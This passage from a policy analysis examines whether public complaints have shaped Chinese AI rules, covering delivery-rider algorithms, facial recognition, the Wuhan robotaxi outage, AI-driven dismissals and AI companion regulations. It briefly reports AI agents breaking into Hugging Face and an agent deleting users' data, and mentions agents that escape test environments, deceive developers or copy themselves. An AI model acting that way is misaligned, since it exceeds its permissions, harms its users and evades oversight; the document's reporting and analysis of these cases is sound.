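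Zero-COVID visibly harmed millions of people for months, but it had Xi's personal backing. The leadership ended the policy when keeping it had become more damaging to them than dropping it. A policy can therefore change even if changing it once looked damaging to the leadership, but public anger alone may not be enough.

| Condition | Cloned-voice fraud | Job losses | Loss of control, before an accident |
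|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes | Yes, though AI's part may be unclear | No |
| Identifiable victims | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk of unrest | Fairly low, because victims are scattered | High if many people lose work together | Very low |
| Low cost to state priorities | Yes | Retraining is cheap, but limiting AI isn't | Testing is cheap, but slowing development isn't |

Before an accident, people who fear losing control of AI have no damage to photograph and no loss to report. The danger is larger because everyone is a potential victim, but this also means that no particular group has a reason to organise. If one of these people wrote to a petition office, it would probably file the letter as a policy suggestion, thank the writer and mark the case as complete.

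Leaders who want to spread AI through the whole economy might still require companies to test for loss of control or report dangerous incidents, because such measures can be inexpensive. Public concern could help persuade them to do this, especially if scientists and officials already favoured it. It would be much less likely to persuade them to slow AI development while they believe that China is behind America.

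An accident that hurt people in China could change three of the four conditions within a day. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was visible, but Chinese citizens had no losses of their own to complain about. If an AI agent shut down a hospital in Chongqing, patients and grieving families would have officials to blame.

Even then, the government might respond by controlling the discussion. In 2011, two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou. People were furious about how officials handled the crash and about corruption in the railway's construction, and the government struggled to contain coverage online. According to *The Art of Storytelling in Authoritarian Regimes*, the crash, which coincided with the Arab Spring uprisings, led the government to reconsider its fairly open approach to online debate.

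## Cases in which public complaints met AI policy

Public anger has changed at least one binding Chinese rule on AI. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into the algorithms that Meituan and Ele.me used to manage food delivery riders. The two companies controlled about 98% of a market that employed six million riders. Their software assigned each order and set its deadline, and the deadlines got shorter as the companies competed. Riders ran red lights to avoid fines for lateness, and some suggested routes went against traffic or through walls.

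*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du 2022) traces the response to the article, which got more than 3 million views on Weibo within a month. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of "flexible time" the day after publication, while Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer, which many people saw as passing the problem on to customers. State media joined in the criticism. In July 2021, seven government bodies told the platforms to stop setting deadlines with the "strictest algorithm" and use a "moderate" one. A month later, the CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms. Most of the draft was about news feeds and other online content, but it included a clause requiring companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.

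Advisers who had helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article and the outcry prompted the clause (*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, 2024). Their account is better evidence than the order of events, which doesn't prove that the outcry caused the clause. The clause also had little to do with the CAC's usual work on political content, so it is hard to explain without outside pressure.

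The timing helped the riders. In late 2020 the government began a campaign against big technology companies, and it later fined Meituan $530 million for antitrust violations. Sheehan and Du suggest that the article might have been too inflammatory a few years earlier, when the state was championing these companies. Officials already wanted the rules because the Party worried that news apps were choosing what people read, and they added a clause in response to public anger.

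The companies changed their software. Meituan wrote in its public filing with the CAC that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. An engineering manager at one of the two companies told Sheehan that adjusting the algorithm had become a top priority. It is less clear whether riders' lives improved, and anecdotal evidence suggests the work is still gruelling.

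The authorities responded very differently to riders who organised, and police often detained strike leaders. In January 2021 an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages of 5,000 yuan ($770), and shortly afterwards the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser. Sheehan considers it typical of the party-state to arrest organisers while also trying to fix what made them angry.

### How the CAC writes a rule

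Sheehan describes Chinese AI rules as passing through a "policy funnel" with four layers: real-world events, the ideology of Xi and the Party, debate among scholars, journalists and companies, and finally the bureaucracy. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. Xi sets the general direction but doesn't appear to help write particular rules.

One of the CAC's bureaus usually leads the drafting of a regulation. It may consult more than a hundred outside experts and ask some of them to write parts of the text. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus and to other ministries before it goes to the public. Ministries see the revised text again before the CAC publishes the final version. By the time an ordinary person can comment, officials have probably settled most of the important questions.

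People can have more influence earlier, by complaining online. The CAC notices outcries quickly because it monitors and censors online discussion, and Sheehan finds it unusually responsive to them. In August 2019 the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and people criticised it over privacy and the risk of misinformation. That November the CAC issued rules banning the use of deep learning to make fake news and requiring labels on fake video and audio. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a "slapdash response" to the outcry, and many of their requirements were vague.

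Companies can influence the rules without any public outcry. In May 2020, Tencent's research arm published a report arguing that the word "deepfake" unfairly stigmatised AI-generated content and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. The Party's Central Committee still used "deepfake" that December, but the CAC's draft regulation of January 2022 used Tencent's term.

Companies and experts also seem to have done more than the public to soften the 2023 rules on generative AI. The CAC's April draft required both training data and chatbots' output to be "true and accurate". Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called this a potentially insurmountable hurdle, because chatbots make things up. After a month of public comment, the final version in July asked providers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted developers that don't offer their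 systems to the public.

The CAC doesn't appear to have published the comments or explained which ones it used, so outsiders can't be sure who persuaded it to revise the draft. But companies had the most to lose from the draft, and scholars had the expertise to explain why it wouldn't work. Ordinary users had much less reason to care about the legal standard for training data. Other ministries may also have influenced the changes. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final version, including those in charge of economic planning, science and industry. The antitrust regulator had probably got a clause on monopolies added to the 2021 algorithm rules in the same way.

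### The man who sued a safari park

Guo Bing, a law scholar, sued Hangzhou Safari Park in 2019 after it replaced fingerprint checks for annual pass holders with facial recognition. In November 2020 a court ordered the park to pay him 1,038 yuan (about $160) and delete his facial data. An appeal court later ordered it to delete his fingerprints as well. But the courts treated the case mainly as a breach of contract and refused to invalidate the park's notices about face scans, so the park didn't have to change its policy for other visitors.

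National rules have since moved towards Guo's position. In July 2021 the Supreme People's Court told judges to side with residents who wanted to enter their housing compound without a face scan. Since June 2025, rules from the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security have barred organisations from making face scans the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work just as well.

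The lawsuit made the problem famous, but its effect on these rules is uncertain. The national legislature had put a personal information law on its agenda in 2018, a year before Guo sued. The specific rules on facial recognition came more than five years after the suit, and many other people complained about face scanners in the meantime. Unlike in the delivery case, no drafter is known to have credited the lawsuit with a particular clause.

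The 2025 rules also allow facial recognition cameras in public places where public security requires them, so they restrict zoos and property managers much more than the police. Guo sued a tourist attraction, but Lao Dongyan, the Tsinghua law professor whom the authorities later censored, was criticising the state when she objected that same year to facial recognition in Beijing's subway.

### Robotaxis in Wuhan

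Taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the government to slow the roll-out of driverless taxis, which they blamed for taking their work, according to The Economist's *Why China’s government worries about AI*. No restriction is known to have followed. The robotaxis belong to Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, and Wuhan is its largest fully driverless operating area in China.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred of Apollo Go's cars stalled in the middle of the road. The news portal ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that they blocked major ring roads, that other vehicles ran into some of them, and that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The emergency button inside the car brought no effective help. Another passenger told reporters he had called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Police said nobody was hurt.

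Apollo Go suspended its service across the city the next day, and a transport official promised that the authorities would publish the findings of an investigation. Senior officials, including some from the Ministry of Public Security, met to discuss such incidents. The government also stopped issuing robotaxi permits for several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). It started again in July, when the company Momenta got a licence to test in Shenzhen (Tessier, 2026, *Robotaxis en Chine*).

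The outage therefore slowed robotaxis far more than the petition did, at least for a while. Stranded passengers and others did call the police, but the breakdown itself explains the slowdown better than their complaints do, because officials would soon have noticed a hundred cars blocking the ring roads anyway. The breakdown also gave officials a reason to act that was unrelated to protecting taxi drivers from competition.

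By early August, people in three outlying districts could call the cars again. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reports that the company still hadn't disclosed exactly what went wrong or how it had fixed it. According to Ifeng, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safety procedure that stopped them where they were.

A mandatory national standard would require self-driving cars to cope safely without a connection. Its drafters finished the text on 16 June, only eleven weeks after the outage, so they had probably started before it, though it may have affected what they wrote.

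### Workers replaced by AI

Two rulings have favoured workers who lost their jobs to AI. In December 2025 the Beijing city government published a ruling that replacement by AI was not a valid reason for companies to fire employees. A commentary in state media accused companies that fired workers for this reason of "offloading" the risks of new technology onto them. In June 2026 Wang wrote that a Chinese court had recently ruled against a company that fired a man on the grounds that AI had taken his job.

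Disputes like these depend partly on who should bear the consequences of a business decision. Chinese labour law lets an employer dismiss a worker with notice when a major change in circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out. If a company's own decision to buy AI software counted as such a change, the company could create grounds for dismissal whenever it liked.

These rulings would not have happened without the workers' complaints, but it is harder to tell whether wider public anxiety affected the outcome. The Beijing government publicised its ruling when fear for jobs was probably growing, and doing so was an easy way to reassure people. State media could then present China as a country that both spreads AI and protects workers.

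The rulings have limited reach because earlier decisions don't generally bind Chinese courts and each worker has to bring a case. Companies were still laying people off in August 2026, when ABC News reported on the Beijing programmer Fei Zhaojun and his 160 colleagues. Rules on dismissal also do little for people who work from project to project, such as actors, who have no dismissal to challenge when nobody hires them. According to Chinese media cited in the ABC report, the number of live-action short dramas made for phones fell by about 75% in a year as producers turned to AI.

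### OpenClaw

During the craze for the AI agent OpenClaw in spring 2026, some users found that it had deleted sensitive data, and local media reported that agents were running up computing bills without their owners realising. The authorities were more concerned about hacking and data leaks. The craze soon faded, and people began paying to have the software uninstalled.

Technical advice on security explains the official response to OpenClaw better than users' complaints do. Regulators banned the agent in banks and other sensitive sectors but only warned home users. If complaints had been the main reason for the response, it would probably have protected the people who complained. Officials may still have taken the users' stories as further proof that the agent was risky.

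The restriction worked against the state's push for rapid AI adoption, but the effect was limited because the ban covered only sensitive sectors. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had encouraged the craze because they sell computing power, and agents use a lot of it.

### Rules on AI companions

China's rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026, resulted more from the work of experts and from American lawsuits than from any known campaign by the Chinese public. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) found that Chinese policy specialists often cited the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.ai chatbot. No case in China had received comparable publicity. Experts then added emotional dependence on AI to the second edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, and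 the CAC published draft rules that December.

Chinese experts also studied foreign laws. Fudan University published a comparison of the laws that New York and California passed in 2025. California requires chatbots to remind users to take a break after three hours of continuous use, and China requires a reminder after two.

Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) mentions "calls for tighter regulation" but doesn't say who made them. It also cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20% of whom said they only wanted to chat with AI rather than real people. Those answers might alarm a parent or an official, but they weren't complaints. Parents probably did worry, and the authorities had already acted against individual apps. In June 2025, for example, the CAC's Shanghai office summoned the makers of one chat app over sexually suggestive content that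 harmed minors.

Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* compares the December draft with the final rules of April 2026:

| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally with users | Only services with "sustained" emotional interaction |
| User mentions self-harm | A human must take over the conversation | The provider must offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
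| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for any use | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Virtual relatives for elderly users | Banned | Allowed |
| Virtual partners or relatives for minors | A guardian had to agree to companionship services | Banned |

Most of these changes reduced the burden on companies. Singer and Sheehan had predicted in February that the CAC might soften or drop the requirement on training data, because almost every AI company trains on users' chats. But some objections were about users' welfare. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation about suicide could make things worse. The ban on virtual partners for minors, by contrast, made the rules stricter. There is no public evidence that parents pushed for it, though they would be an obvious source of pressure.

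The best-documented complaints came from people who wanted to keep their AI companions. On 15 July, ByteDance and Alibaba closed the features that let users create AI characters in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a doctoral student's research on such losses and interviews with affected users. One user, Chen, had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with an agent based on her ex-boyfriend. She tried to recreate the agent on other platforms and joined a "rights-protection group", but ByteDance didn't restore Doubao's feature.

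*Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, acknowledged that some Weibo users disapproved of the closures. The rules don't ban virtual partners for adults, but they forbid services that induce emotional dependence. Just Security notes that the rules leave providers to judge much of what counts as "sustained emotional interaction". For a large company, dropping the feature was safer than risking a violation, particularly if the feature made little money.

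### Which complaints worked

| Case | Trigger | Channel | Outcome | Cost to state goals | Did complaints cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery algorithms | Magazine investigation | Press and social media | Clause protecting workers | Low, because the state was already curbing platforms | Yes, in large part |
| Riders' strikes | Pay and conditions | Collective action | Police detained leaders | High, because strikes challenge political control | They led to arrests |
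| Zao | Face-swapping app | Social media and press | Labelling rules | Low | Probably |
| Facial recognition by businesses | Safari park's face scans | Lawsuit | Small payment, then national limits years later | Low | The payment, yes; the limits, possibly |
| Facial recognition by the state | Subway scanning | A professor's public criticism | Censorship | High | No policy change |
| Generative AI draft | Strict accuracy rule | Comments and consultation | Softer final rules | None, since softer rules helped the industry | Probably companies and experts more than citizens |
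| Wuhan taxi drivers | Lost work | Petition | No known limit | High | No policy change |
| Wuhan outage | Cars stopped in traffic | Calls to police | Suspension and permit freeze | Moderate and temporary | The breakdown mattered more |
| Dismissals | AI replaced workers | Individual labour disputes | Rulings for workers | Fairly low | Yes, for those workers |
| OpenClaw | Security flaws and lost data | Press and experts | Warnings and partial ban | Moderate | Unclear |
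| Companion rules | American cases and expert concern | Expert advice | New rules | Fairly low | Little evidence |
| Companion users | Deleted characters | Social media and a users' group | No restoration | Low | No policy change |

The complaints with the clearest effects were about private companies, and the state could satisfy them without giving up anything it badly wanted. Complaints about police powers or the spread of driverless cars achieved little. This fits the idea that public opinion matters more when the state has to sacrifice little to respond. Users of AI companions had lost something they cared about, and helping them would also have required little sacrifice, but that wasn't enough. There were few signs that they might cause unrest, and officials already thought some of their attachments were harmful.

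These cases can't show how often complaints succeed. Journalists and researchers are more likely to write about a complaint that led to a new rule than about one that a petition office filed without acting on. Censors also hide some of the failures. The true success rate is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

### Is any of this about loss of control?

None of these complaints was about people losing control of advanced AI. The Wuhan outage came closest in one respect, because passengers couldn't make the cars move. But a safety procedure had stopped the cars, which is nearly the opposite of an AI system that people can't stop. The outage is more useful as a hint of how officials might handle an accident with a more capable system. They halted the service quickly, promised an explanation and let the cars return after four months, while the company did not disclose the details.

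The official response to OpenClaw is more relevant. After the craze, the government asked experts to propose rules for agents, and these rules could eventually cover agents that ignore instructions or escape a test environment. But the request followed security warnings and stories of deleted files, not any known public demand for protection against rogue AI.

Expert advice explains official action on loss of control better than public pressure does. The first two editions of the Safety Governance Framework addressed this risk in 2024 and 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and gave the Chinese public a vivid example. By then, foreign scientists and summits had helped make the subject respectable in Chinese policy circles. The third edition came out in September, two months after the break-in, so its drafters may have had the incident in mind. But the earlier editions also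 came out in September, so the timing alone isn't evidence that the drafters were reacting to it.

The companion rules show that a foreign case and expert concern can be enough to produce binding rules in China without a known domestic scandal. The second edition of the framework named both emotional dependence and loss of control. Within four months the CAC had drafted binding rules on emotional dependence, but it still hasn't drafted any on loss of control.

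One likely reason is that officials already had tools for dealing with addiction. China limits how long minors can play video games and requires mobile internet providers to offer a special mode for minors, so the CAC could adapt familiar measures such as reminders and parental controls. It has no comparable measures for AI systems that might deceive their developers or copy themselves, and experts are still working out how to test for those behaviors.
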